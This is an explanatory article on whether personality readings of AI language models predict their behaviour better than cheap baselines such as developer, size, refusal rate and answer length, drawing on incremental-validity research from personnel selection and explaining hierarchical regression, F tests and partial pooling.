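# Do personality readings of AI models predict behaviour better than simple baselines?

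## What does it mean for a personality reading to beat a cheap guess?

A personality reading is a score or description that assigns a trait, such as caution or agreeableness, to an AI model. These models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write answers and, increasingly, to carry out tasks with other software. Researchers base the readings on a model's answers to questionnaires, the way it writes, or the impression it makes on a judge. Outside research, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, a public page where buyers compare models on price and speed, now also ranks them on eight personality indexes.

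Suppose a bank wants a model for routine office jobs and picks one that a profiling tool labels "cautious". Some weeks later, the model declines to delete a folder of customer records until a human approves. The label may well be right, but a colleague who knew only which company had trained the model would have made the same prediction, because developers advertise traits like this. The bank therefore learned nothing from the label that it couldn't have learned from the developer's name. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) collected the public documents in which developers describe their models, and two annotators matched the wording to pairs of opposite traits. "Careful" against "brave" was among the three most frequent pairs for both Google and OpenAI.

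The colleague's guess is a trivial baseline, a prediction made only from facts that are very easy to obtain, such as the model's developer, size or usual answer length. A personality reading is useful for prediction if it improves on that guess.

### How researchers take a reading

The first personality readings of AI models came from questionnaires. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five", the traits that psychologists most often use to describe people (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use much the same method. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese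 and in English, five times each. The model picks a point on a scale for every item, and the researchers combine the items into trait scores. Where a model gave no valid answer even after retries, Shao and colleagues recorded the missing answer as data, since a model may treat a question about its social life, for example, as inapplicable.

A reading can also come from what a model writes when nobody asks it to describe itself. Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026), in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, showed 15 models seven ambiguous pictures from a 1930s psychological test and had each model write 63 stories about them. Other models then scored the stories on eight clinical scales, including one for how aggression is handled. Among other methods, *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) used a cruder tool, a program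 that counts words by psychological category.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the fullest example of ratings by judges. Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests and put each one five times to 25 models from 17 developers, which gave 2,500 answers. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers on five traits, and three AI models rated all of them, though none rated answers from its own developer's models. One of the traits, "guardedness", is close to what the bank's tool meant by caution. Contreras also gave the 25 models a questionnaire on the same traits, so the two kinds of reading can be compared.

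These methods overlap. Dzega and colleagues' scorers are AI judges too, and in *LMLPA* (2024), models answered a personality questionnaire in their own words before an AI rater turned the answers into scores. It also matters what the researchers tested. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, used inkblots, pictures and unfinished sentences, but on models instructed to play a character. Such a reading describes the character at least as much as the underlying model, and it would be of little use to the bank.

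*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a trait purely by behaviour, so a model is truthful or sycophantic to the extent that its outputs consistently fit that description. That definition is enough here, and it requires no view on whether a model has an inner life. But it creates a problem, because a reading taken from behaviour can be a sample of the same behaviour it is supposed to predict.

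### Prediction, or the same thing measured twice

The criterion is the behaviour a reading is supposed to predict. In the bank's case, it might be the share of risky office tasks the model declines during its first three months. Researchers have to measure the criterion separately from the reading.

Both requirements are easy to miss. Serapio-García and colleagues tested their trait scores against outside criteria, which were eleven further psychological tests. This is ordinary practice in test construction and can show that a score is consistent with other scores, but whether one questionnaire agrees with another matters little to a bank. The separateness requirement is missed if a judge reads a hundred answers and rates the model as guarded, and a colleague then counts the refusals in the same hundred answers. The two numbers will probably agree, but only because the judge noticed the refusals.

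A subtler version arises within a single conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave models a questionnaire and then a behavioural task, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one. In the same conversation, the model can still see its questionnaire answers when the task begins. If it has just written that it intends to play a card game carefully, and then does so, it may only be following what it wrote. In a fresh conversation it can't see those answers. This matches the bank's situation, because nobody repeats the personality test before each deletion request.

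Psychologists say a measure has concurrent validity if it agrees with another measure taken at the same time, and predictive validity if it agrees with a later outcome. For a language model, the number of days between the two measurements probably matters less than whether they share any text. Time still matters, because a developer can update a model without changing its name, and last spring's reading would then describe a model the bank no longer runs.

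### The statistical vocabulary

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. For example, we could plot 25 models by their caution scores and the share of risky tasks each declined. A correlation of +1 would mean the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 would mean they lie on a falling one, and 0 would mean the two measures have no straight-line relation.

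Variance measures how widely the models spread around their average on the criterion. The variance explained is the share of that spread a predictor accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variance.

Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that is not noise. One way to check it is to repeat the measurement, so Shao and colleagues ran every questionnaire five times. Contreras checked the reliability of the human ratings by randomly splitting each model's ratings into two halves and comparing them. Noise in either the reading or the criterion moves the observed correlation towards zero, so a weak correlation can mean that the trait has no bearing on the behaviour or that one of the two measures is noisy. High reliability is not evidence that a reading predicts anything, because a model can give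 the same inaccurate description of itself every time.

A reading's simple validity is its correlation with the criterion, with nothing else taken into account, and this correlation is what impressed the bank. Incremental validity is how much prediction improves when the reading is added to the trivial baseline. The idea comes from personnel selection, where employers wanted to know what a new test would add to the information they already had about an applicant.

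To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the cheap facts explain 40% of the variance in declined tasks, the caution score alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 42%. The caution score has respectable simple validity, but 28 of its 30 percentage points overlap with what the cheap facts already explain, so the bank would be paying for two additional points of explained variance.

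In this example the reading explains less than the baseline, 30 to 40, but still adds a little to it. A reading that explains more than the baseline on its own must also add to it, because the two together explain at least as much as the reading alone. Incremental validity is therefore the more lenient of the two tests.

### Which models, or which situations?

"Does personality predict behaviour?" can mean either which models will do more of something or in which situations a given model will do it. These two questions need different data.

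A model caves in when it abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Suppose model A caves in on 10% of law questions and 30% of chemistry questions, while model B caves in on 50% and 70%. Someone who knows only that B is more agreeable can rank the models correctly, but can't tell that both cave in more often on chemistry than on law. Predicting that requires knowing how the subjects differ, which isn't enough to rank the models.

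Contreras's study is relevant to choosing between models. Each model gets one score per trait and one value on the criterion, so there are 25 points to correlate. Collecting 25,000 answers instead of 2,500 would make each point less noisy but add no more points. That would require testing more models, and there aren't many available, especially as several come from the same few developers.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests predictions of how a model's behaviour varies across situations. In one of the nine evaluations, the situations are subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model caves in each subject. A prediction method has to give a rate for every subject, and it does well if its rates rise and fall with the measured ones. This test needs many subjects but in principle only one model, though the result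 would then hold only for that model.

A single trait score cannot pass this second test. A model's "agreeable" score is the same for law as for chemistry, and Blandfort and Pawar give zero to any method that predicts the same rate everywhere. The developer's name fails for the same reason. To predict differences between situations, a reading would also have to specify where the trait appears. The natural simple baseline is the cross-model mean, which predicts an untested model's behaviour in a situation from the average measured behaviour of other models in that situation.

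Kocielnik and colleagues' design is closer to the second question than to the first. They correlated questionnaire answers with behaviour within each of 11 models, across about 54 runs with different sampling settings and instruction wording. A high correlation would mean that a model behaves more cautiously in the runs where it reports more caution, but the bank could not use that to choose among the 11 models.

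### What the cheap predictors are and where they come from

A model's developer, meaning the organisation that trained it, is public and free to look up, and its family nearly always is too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses "family" for models from one provider that share features such as their initial training but differ in size or later tuning. A developer can have more than one family (Google has both Gemini and Gemma), so the two are not interchangeable, and Shao and colleagues record provider, family and version separately.

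A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. This number is public for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Artificial Analysis lists it only for those models. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one answer, so researchers may have to choose between the total and the "active" count. Developers seldom disclose the size of the closed models that most people use. Nikolić (2026) points out in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* that size then cannot serve as a control variable, and offers a partial remedy by estimating a lower bound from how well a model predicts the next word of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Size can also be estimated from a model's factual knowledge, but only roughly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a 90% range of 1.7 to 17.1 trillion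 parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Often the best available substitute is the developer's own product range, where a "mini" version is presumably smaller than the model it is named after.

Measuring a model's refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of requests that it declines, takes a little work. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used two public sets of harmless requests that merely sound sensitive, one with 962 requests and the other with 214. A second model labelled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the refusal rate was the share of responses with either refusal label. The rate varies with the choice of requests and can also depend on their framing. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biology requests, some models' rates change a great deal with the framing. A refusal rate therefore means little unless its prompt set is named. If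 the behaviour being predicted is also a kind of refusal, it must be measured on different prompts from those used for the refusal rate.

Verbosity, the average length of a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, is the easiest to measure because it only requires counting words. Artificial Analysis reports the average number of output tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text) that each model uses per task. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, this count includes reasoning tokens that the user may never see, so a model that generates many reasoning tokens before a one-line answer would appear verbose.

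Even the two predictors that require testing can need less of it than the personality reading they are compared with. The refusal rate above takes 1,176 prompts per model. Contreras's questionnaire and a standard human inventory given for comparison together took about 10,000 answers per model.

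## What did personnel selection learn about tests that add little?

Psychologists who test people asked decades earlier whether a new test adds enough to be worth using. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the question to the 1950s, when some test specialists began to argue that a new test for personnel decisions should improve on the best methods employers already had. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest named this idea incremental validity. He held that a test had to improve on a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, rather than only on chance, and ideally on simpler and cheaper tests as well. Paul Meehl had already argued in 1959 that the extra accuracy should also bring some benefit to the person tested, such as a more effective treatment.

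In a 1973 textbook, Jerry Wiggins added base rates and money to the comparison. A base rate is how common an outcome is. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 applicants would steal from their employer, and that an honesty test flags 80% of the thieves and 20% of everyone else (the numbers are invented). The test flags 40 thieves and 190 honest people, and it classifies 800 of the 1,000 correctly. An employer who assumes that nobody would steal classifies 950 correctly. The test is still informative, because 17% of the applicants it flags would steal, compared with 5% of all applicants. Whether it is worth buying depends on its price, the cost of a theft and the cost of turning away 190 honest people. Wiggins also warned that a result found at one base rate may not hold at another. The bank would have this problem if nearly every model on the market asked before deleting customer records.

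For a long time few researchers ran the comparison. When Howard Garb reviewed clinical assessment in 1984, only 32 studies met his criteria, and nobody had tested many of the most common measures in this way. Biographical data and the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, improved some predictions, but a videotape of an interview added nothing to the transcript. Personnel psychology made much more progress. This doesn't surprise Hunsley and Meyer, because the field has clearly defined outcomes to predict, such as job success and staff turnover, and employers have money at stake.

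### Ranking methods by what they add

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 85 years of this research. They compared how well 19 ways of choosing employees correlated with job performance, usually measured by supervisors' ratings. Their figures are averages from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

Schmidt and Hunter put general mental ability, roughly what an intelligence test measures, first. Among the methods that suit every kind of job, it had the highest correlation with performance and cost the least to apply. The correlation was 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, based on a US Department of Labor analysis of more than 32,000 employees, and ranged from 0.23 in completely unskilled work to 0.58 in professional and managerial work. For each of the other 18 methods, they then calculated how much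 adding it to a test of mental ability would raise the correlation above 0.51.

| Method | Correlation with performance | Correlation with mental ability | Both together | Gain over 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness test | 0.31 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
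| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Graphology (handwriting analysis) | 0.02 | 0 (assumed) | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Integrity tests are meant to screen out people likely to steal, fight or drink at work. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed procedure. Biographical questionnaires ask about an applicant's past, such as sports played or offices held in student organisations.

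The table shows gains in correlation. Adding the integrity test raises the share of variance explained from 26% to about 42%. Schmidt and Hunter argue that the money an employer gains from better hiring is proportional to the correlation, so by their reckoning adding an integrity test makes selection 27% more valuable.

A method's own correlation with performance turns out to be a poor guide to its gain. The biographical questionnaire does slightly better than the conscientiousness test when each is used alone, but it adds almost nothing. The reason is overlap, and the formula for two predictors shows how it works. If r₁ and r₂ are the two methods' correlations with performance and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, the best combination of the two has a correlation R with performance, where

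R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

Conscientiousness is uncorrelated with mental ability, so the formula simplifies to 0.51² + 0.31², which is 0.36, and R is 0.60. The biographical questionnaire correlates at 0.50 with mental ability, and R² is only 0.27 and R is 0.52. Schmidt and Hunter infer that the questionnaire is partly an indirect measure of mental ability, which the employer has already measured.

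Personality does fairly well in this table, so the history gives no reason to dismiss trait readings in advance. Conscientiousness is a weaker predictor than mental ability, but it predicts something different. The gains are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Schmidt and Hunter calculated them from average correlations in separate bodies of research and guessed some of the overlaps. For reference checks, they had no data on the overlap with mental ability and assumed it was zero, which, as they point out, favours the method.

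### What if the first predictor was overrated?

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, concluded that many of these correlations were too high, mainly because of a standard correction. An employer only sees the job performance of the people it hires. If it hired the top scorers on a test, their scores lie close together, which weakens the correlation. Researchers therefore scale it back up to estimate what it would have been among all applicants.

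The right size of correction depends on how the firm hired. If it took the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores among those hired is about 60% of the spread among all applicants, and the correction raises the correlation by 67%. But in many studies, researchers give a new test to current employees, whom the firm chose by some other method. That selection hardly narrows the spread of scores on the new test, so the proper correction is generally below 10%. Researchers had often calculated a correction from studies of applicants and applied it to every study they had.

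In the revised estimates, mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and structured interviews from 0.51 to 0.42. Integrity tests fell from 0.41 to 0.31 and conscientiousness from 0.31 to 0.19, both because of newer data rather than the correction. The integrity figure is especially uncertain because it is the average of two meta-analytic estimates, 0.44 and 0.18, and an attempt to explain why they differ failed. Sackett and colleagues left graphology's figure unchanged because the earlier reports contained too little information to check it.

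Some personnel psychologists consider the revision premature. One objection is that Sackett and colleagues often made no correction where they lacked the data for a proper one, which could make their estimates too low. When they tried more generous assumptions, their estimate for mental ability rose to 0.36 at most, still well below 0.51.

They also suggest that researchers could judge other methods against the structured interview, now the strongest predictor. This would change which methods appear to add little. If we take the revised figures and keep Schmidt and Hunter's correlation of 0.30 between the two methods, an ability test and a structured interview together correlate at about 0.46 with performance. Adding the interview to the ability test raises the correlation by 0.15, but adding the ability test to the interview raises it by only 0.04. How much an employer gains from either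 method therefore depends on whether they already use the other.

So the size of a gain depends on the baseline. Sechrest's rule was to start with information that is easy to get and routinely available, which for an AI model means its developer, family and size. Structured interviews fit the rule less well than ability tests do, because they take too long to give to every applicant when a job attracts thousands.

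### Traits that help with some behaviours and not others

Project A, a research programme that the US Army began in 1982, shows that a single figure for "job performance" can hide differences among its components. In 1985 its researchers tested 9,500 soldiers in 19 jobs. *Project A Validity Results* (McHenry, Hough and colleagues, 1990) analysed nine of those jobs and split performance into five components. The Army already gave every recruit an aptitude test, so that was the natural baseline. *Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel* (Campbell and Zook, 1991) reports the effect of adding four temperament scores, for adjustment, dependability, achievement and physical condition.

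| Component of performance | Aptitude test alone | Temperament alone | Both together | Gain from temperament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core technical skill | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| General soldiering | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Effort and leadership | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Personal discipline | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Fitness and military bearing | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

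Temperament scores have a correlation of 0.25 with technical skill but add nothing to the aptitude test's prediction of it. Someone who saw only that correlation might have recommended the temperament questionnaire for picking good mechanics. For discipline, the aptitude test poorly predicts which soldiers will stay out of trouble, and adding the temperament scores more than doubles the correlation. If the Army had averaged the five components of job performance into one score, it would have found a modest gain and missed that nearly all of it came from three components.

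The gains were largest where the trait resembled the behaviour. Among the four temperament scores, dependability contributed most to predicting discipline, and physical condition contributed most to predicting fitness and bearing. The fitness result is unsurprising, since soldiers who describe themselves as fit tend to be fit, but it suggests that a narrow question about a behaviour can predict it better than a broad trait does. Sackett and colleagues report a similar pattern in civilian jobs. Conscientiousness correlates at 0.25 with performance if the questionnaire asks how people behave at work, and at 0.19 in studies that don't separate such questionnaires from general ones.

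The results also depended on how the researchers measured performance. The scores for effort and leadership included ratings by other people, and raters tend to let a general impression influence everything they rate. Campbell and Zook report that when the researchers statistically removed what all the ratings had in common, the aptitude test's correlation with effort and leadership rose from 0.31 to 0.46, while temperament's fell from 0.33 to 0.31, so temperament went from being the slightly better predictor to clearly the worse one. A study that used an AI judge to score a model's behaviour could have the same problem.

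These results are concurrent, since the soldiers were already in their jobs when they took the tests. Even so, they suggest that asking whether personality readings "work" for AI models in general could be misleading. A caution score might not improve a forecast of how many office tasks a model completes correctly, but still considerably improve a forecast of how often it asks for approval first.

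### Inkblots and handwriting

The personality measures discussed so far are questionnaires that ask people about themselves. Psychologists and employers have also tried to judge character from material in which people don't describe themselves, as researchers now do with the stories and everyday answers that AI models write. These methods have a poor record with people.

In projective tests, a person responds to something ambiguous, and the psychologist takes the response as a sign of personality. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000), in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, reviewed three of them: the Rorschach inkblots, drawings of human figures, and the Thematic Apperception Test, the same picture test that Dzega and colleagues later gave to 15 AI models. They found support for a small number of the inkblot and picture test scores, and none for the large majority. With a few exceptions,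 the scores did not consistently add information beyond other test data. This weakens the supporters' main argument, that projective tests pick up things people can't or won't report in a questionnaire. The tests are also slow to give and score, and psychologists need long training to use them.

The published research made projective tests look better than they were. When Lilienfeld and colleagues pooled studies on whether the three tests could detect child sexual abuse, the published studies showed markedly larger effects than the unpublished ones. Some of the tests did better than chance, but independent teams had replicated almost none of the findings. The tests remained popular despite these problems. In a 1995 survey, 82% of clinical psychologists said they gave the Rorschach at least occasionally.

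Graphologists claim to read personality from handwriting. Schmidt and Hunter cite a 1979 report that 85% of French firms routinely used graphology in hiring. Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and colleagues (1986), in *Can Graphology Predict Occupational Success?*, tested the method unusually well. Graphologists read short autobiographies that bank employees had written by hand, and rated the writers on traits relevant to their jobs. The employees' supervisors rated them on the same traits, and the study used these ratings as the criterion. The two sets of ratings typically correlated at between 0.2 and 0.3, which on its own looks like modest evidence that graphology works.

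But an autobiography has content as well as handwriting, so the researchers added two comparisons. A clinical psychologist who knew nothing about graphology rated the same texts and did about as well as the graphologists. A simple formula combining plain facts from the texts, such as the writer's education, did better than any of the human judges. A second study removed the helpful content. Forty successful professionals each wrote out the same kind of text, and graphologists did not do significantly better than chance at identifying which of eight professions each writer belonged to.

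*The predictive validity of graphological inferences* (Neter and Ben-Shakhar, 1989) later pooled 17 studies, covering 63 graphologists, 51 other judges and 1,223 pieces of writing. When the writing had informative content, graphologists' judgements had correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 with the criteria, and psychologists with no training in graphology did better. In the few cases with neutral content, the graphologists' correlations were close to zero. This suggests that the graphologists were relying on what the writing said, which people without their training could also use.

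The same design would suit AI models well. Researchers could replace the simple formula with a prediction based only on refusals and answer length. If that prediction of the model's later behaviour is as accurate as the judge's, whatever the judge detects about the model's character isn't improving its predictions. Researchers could also copy the second study by giving the judge only answers of similar length, with no refusals, and checking whether its ratings still predict later behaviour.

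### Good tests, badly combined

Schmidt and Hunter's gains assume that the employer combines the two scores using the best possible weights. The standard method, regression, estimates these weights from data on people whose performance is already known. The weights are 0.45 for mental ability and 0.13 for the biographical questionnaire, so the questionnaire counts less than a third as much.

Many employers simply put both scores on the same scale and add them, which gives each a weight of one. These unit weights need no data on past employees, but *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (Sackett, Dahlke and colleagues, 2017) showed that they can wipe out the gain from a second test, or even make the prediction worse than using the first test alone.

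The arithmetic is short. With unit weights, the correlation between the sum of the two scores and performance is

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + r₁₂)).

With unit weights, mental ability and the biographical questionnaire together have a correlation of 0.50 with performance, just below the 0.51 that the ability test reaches by itself. A weak predictor can also lower the correlation even if it doesn't overlap with the ability test. Years of job experience have a correlation of 0.18 with performance and none with mental ability. Adding them to the ability test with the best weights raises the correlation from 0.51 to 0.54, but unit weights lower it to 0.49 because experience then counts as much as ability. Adding a graphologist's score to the ability test with unit weights would lower the correlation to 0.37. The integrity test is nearly as strong as the ability test and doesn't overlap with it, so combining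 the two with unit weights loses almost nothing, and the correlation stays at 0.65.

The formula also gives the threshold at which adding a second test with equal weight improves prediction. If the two tests are uncorrelated, the second test's correlation with performance must be at least 41% of the first's. If they correlate at 0.50, it must be at least 73%, and the biographical questionnaire falls just short at 69%. Murphy (2019), in *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease the validity*, extended the result to a more general setting and found that the outcome depends on the trade-off between how well the tests predict and how strongly they correlate with one another.

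Some employers use tests as hurdles instead of adding the scores together, so only applicants who pass the first test take the second. Sackett, Dahlke and colleagues found that this can also change whether a second test is worth having.

If the bank ranked AI models by the plain average of a refusal rate and a caution score, it would be using unit weights. If that ranking predicted behaviour less well than the refusal rate alone, the caution score might still add useful information at a lower weight. To find out, the bank would have to estimate the weights from data on how models had behaved.

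## How is the added prediction calculated?

To find out what a personality reading adds, researchers run the regression twice, once with only the baseline facts as predictors and once with the reading as well, and compare how closely the two versions fit the data. Psychologists call this hierarchical regression. The name is confusing because "hierarchical" can also refer to multilevel models, a separate technique for grouped data. The University of Virginia Library's *Hierarchical Linear Regression* opens with a note on the difference.

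### Fit the baseline, add the reading, compare

Suppose the bank has data on 25 models (all the numbers in this example are invented). The criterion is the share of risky office tasks that each model declined. The baseline has three predictors, namely the model's size, its refusal rate on a separate set of requests, and the average length of its answers. The regression equation is

predicted share = a + b₁ × size + b₂ × refusal rate + b₃ × answer length.

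For each model, the error is the gap between the predicted share and the actual one. The regression chooses a and the weights so that the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. R², the share of variance explained, compares that sum with the squared errors of someone who predicts the average share for every model:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the regression) / (squared errors of the average).

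Suppose R² is 0.40. The bank then adds the caution score with its own weight, b₄, and re-estimates all the weights. R² rises to 0.48, so the gain, ΔR², is 0.08, or eight percentage points of variance.

ΔR² is never negative. The baseline is just the larger regression with b₄ fixed at zero, which is why statisticians call the two nested, and freeing b₄ can only improve the fit or leave it unchanged. Even a column of random numbers would raise R² a little. The F test checks whether the gain is larger than chance gains usually are:

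F = (ΔR² / q) / ((1 − R²) / (n − k − 1)).

Here q is the number of predictors added, n is the number of models, and k is the number of predictors in the larger regression, whose R² goes into the formula. The residual degrees of freedom, n − k − 1, are roughly the amount of data left for judging the errors once the regression has estimated its weights. The bank's F is 0.08 / (0.52 / 20) = 3.08. This is below the usual threshold of 4.35, which F would exceed in 5% of samples even if the caution score added nothing. With this baseline, the score would have to add almost 11 percentage points to R² to pass.

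Adjusted R² seems to give the bank better news. It lowers R² according to the number of predictors:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1).

Adjusted R² is 0.314 for the baseline and 0.376 for the larger regression, so the caution score still looks useful. But adding one predictor raises adjusted R² whenever F is above 1, and with 20 degrees of freedom that would happen for about a third of worthless readings. Missing the threshold doesn't show that the score is worthless either, because the same two unadjusted R² values would pass it with 33 models.

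The bank should fix the order in which predictors enter the regression before it looks at the results. Hunsley and Meyer advise against stepwise regression, in which software picks the next predictor by how strongly it relates to the criterion in the sample, because this exploits chance patterns that may not recur. They allow it only within the baseline block, where it doesn't matter which simple fact accounts for the prediction. Entering the baseline first is a strict test of the personality reading, because it credits the baseline with all the predictive power the two share. Whether that is always fair is a matter of interpretation.

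### How overlap removes an apparent success

When the baseline is a single predictor, three correlations are enough to calculate the gain. Let r_yx be the correlation between the criterion and the reading, r_yb the correlation between the criterion and the baseline predictor, and r_xb the correlation between the reading and the baseline predictor. Then

ΔR² = (r_yx − r_yb·r_xb)² / (1 − r_xb²).

Suppose the caution score correlates at 0.40 with declined tasks, the refusal rate correlates at 0.50 with them, and the score and the refusal rate correlate at 0.60 with each other. Alone, the caution score explains 16% of the variance in declined tasks. If it were linked to declined tasks only through the refusal rate, it would still correlate with them at 0.50 × 0.60, or 0.30. The added prediction comes from the remaining 0.10, so ΔR² is 0.10² / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.01 / 0.64, or about 1.6%.

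The refusal rate therefore also explained about 90% of what the caution score explained. Hunsley and Meyer suggest reporting this percentage, called "shared over simple", because readers can weigh it against the resources each measure takes. A 90% overlap might be acceptable if the new measure took far fewer resources than the old one, but a personality reading usually takes at least as many as a refusal count.

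ΔR² doesn't show whether the score's weight is positive or negative, because the formula squares the difference in the brackets. If the caution score correlated with declined tasks at 0.20 instead of 0.40, that difference would be −0.10 and ΔR² would again be 1.6%, but the weight would be negative. Among models with the same refusal rate, those with higher caution scores would then decline fewer risky tasks, which is the opposite of what the score's name suggests. Anyone reporting ΔR² should therefore also give the sign of the weight.

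Researchers often report the same result as a correlation. For the semipartial correlation, they remove from the reading whatever the baseline can predict about it, then correlate the remainder with the criterion. Its size is the square root of ΔR² and its sign is that of the reading's weight, so here it is 0.125. For the partial correlation, they also remove whatever the baseline can predict about the criterion. The square of the partial correlation is ΔR² divided by the share of the variance that the baseline left unexplained, and here the correlation is 0.14.

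Hunsley and Meyer propose a semipartial correlation of 0.15 to 0.20 as a reasonable contribution from a third predictor, which means a ΔR² of only 2% to 4%. In the example with 25 models, the semipartial correlation was 0.28, well above their benchmark, but the result still fell short of the F threshold, so the gain is large enough to matter but too uncertain to rely on.

Controlling for other variables sometimes strengthens a correlation. In Contreras's study, models' self-reported "responsiveness", roughly how much they adapt to the user, correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings of the same trait. When Contreras controlled for answer length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation rose to 0.67. With human raters it rose from 0.18 to 0.30, which with only 25 models could still be due to chance (p = 0.18, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up 18% of the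 time if there were no real link). Of the three controls, only answer length is part of the trivial baseline. Contreras didn't control for developer or model size, so the analysis doesn't test whether the questionnaire predicts better than that baseline.

### Why 2.4% can be stronger evidence than 3.5%

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) applies the nested test to 29 language models, using exam scores instead of personality readings. Developers often test models in smaller languages on a machine translation of the MMLU exam. The paper tests whether a model's score on the translated exam improves the prediction of its score on questions originally written in that language, beyond a baseline of the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. The test covers seven sets of these native questions in five Nordic and Baltic languages.

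The largest gain was 12.8 points, for Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams. For Estonian school exams, the translated score added 2.4 points, and Thellmann and colleagues rated the evidence as robust. For questions about Swedish people and events, it added 3.5 points, but they rated this result as null even though the gain was larger.

The baselines explain the difference. In the Estonian case, size and reading comprehension already explained 95.4% of the variance, and the translated exam accounted for about half of the remaining 4.6%. In the Swedish case, we can infer from the p-value of 0.242 that the baseline left roughly 64% unexplained, and the translated exam accounted for only about a twentieth of that. A ΔR² is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline's R².

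Thellmann and colleagues added two checks to the F test. They drew 5,000 bootstrap samples, each made by picking 29 models at random from their 29 with repeats allowed, and looked at how much the translated score's weight varied. They also repeated the regression 17 times, leaving out a different model family each time, and called a result robust only if the weight stayed positive and significant throughout. The result for the Danish citizenship test was significant on the full sample but lost significance when any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen families was left out.

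### What developer labels cost

Size and answer length are numbers, so each takes one weight. Developer is a category, so the equation usually gives each developer its own starting level. Contreras's 25 models come from 17 developers: four models are from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two from DeepSeek, and one from each of the other 13. The regression estimates 17 starting levels and one weight for the reading, which leaves 25 − 18 = 7 residual degrees of freedom.

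If a developer has only one model, the regression can set that developer's level to match the model exactly. The error is then zero whatever the reading was, so the model provides no information about the reading's weight. Only the 12 models from the four developers with more than one model provide that information. The regression compares models only with others from the same developer, such as GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 Nano or Claude Opus with Claude Haiku, and checks whether the one with the higher reading also does more of the behaviour.

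The labels also fit noise very well because they have so many levels to adjust. Even if developers made no difference, 17 labels would explain about two thirds of the variance among 25 models on average. A high R² for a developer baseline therefore means little unless the R² is corrected for the number of labels or the baseline is tested on other models.

The table gives what a single reading would need to pass the F test in a sample like this.

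| Baseline | Residual degrees of freedom | F needed at 5% | Partial correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numerical predictors | 20 | 4.35 | 0.42 |
| Developer labels | 7 | 5.59 | 0.67 |
| Both | 4 | 7.71 | 0.81 |

Controlling for model family labels is practical if the predictor of interest varies within each model. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how users' non-native English affects the answers they get, used answers from 34 models and controlled for size, prompt length, answer length and model family together. Its main predictors were prompt-quality scores, which vary from one answer to the next. A personality reading lacks this advantage because it has only one value per model.

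### Partial pooling

A multilevel model is a compromise between ignoring developers and giving each one a free level. It treats the developers' levels as draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. It then pulls each developer's level towards the overall average, and pulls hardest where there are few models to go on. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The share of a developer's apparent deviation that survives is

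m / (m + σ²/τ²),

where m is the number of its models in the sample, σ² is the variance among models from the same developer, and τ² is the variance between developers. If the two variances are equal, a developer with one model keeps half its deviation and OpenAI, with four, keeps 80%. The half that the developer's level doesn't absorb is still available to the reading, so the 13 single models count again.

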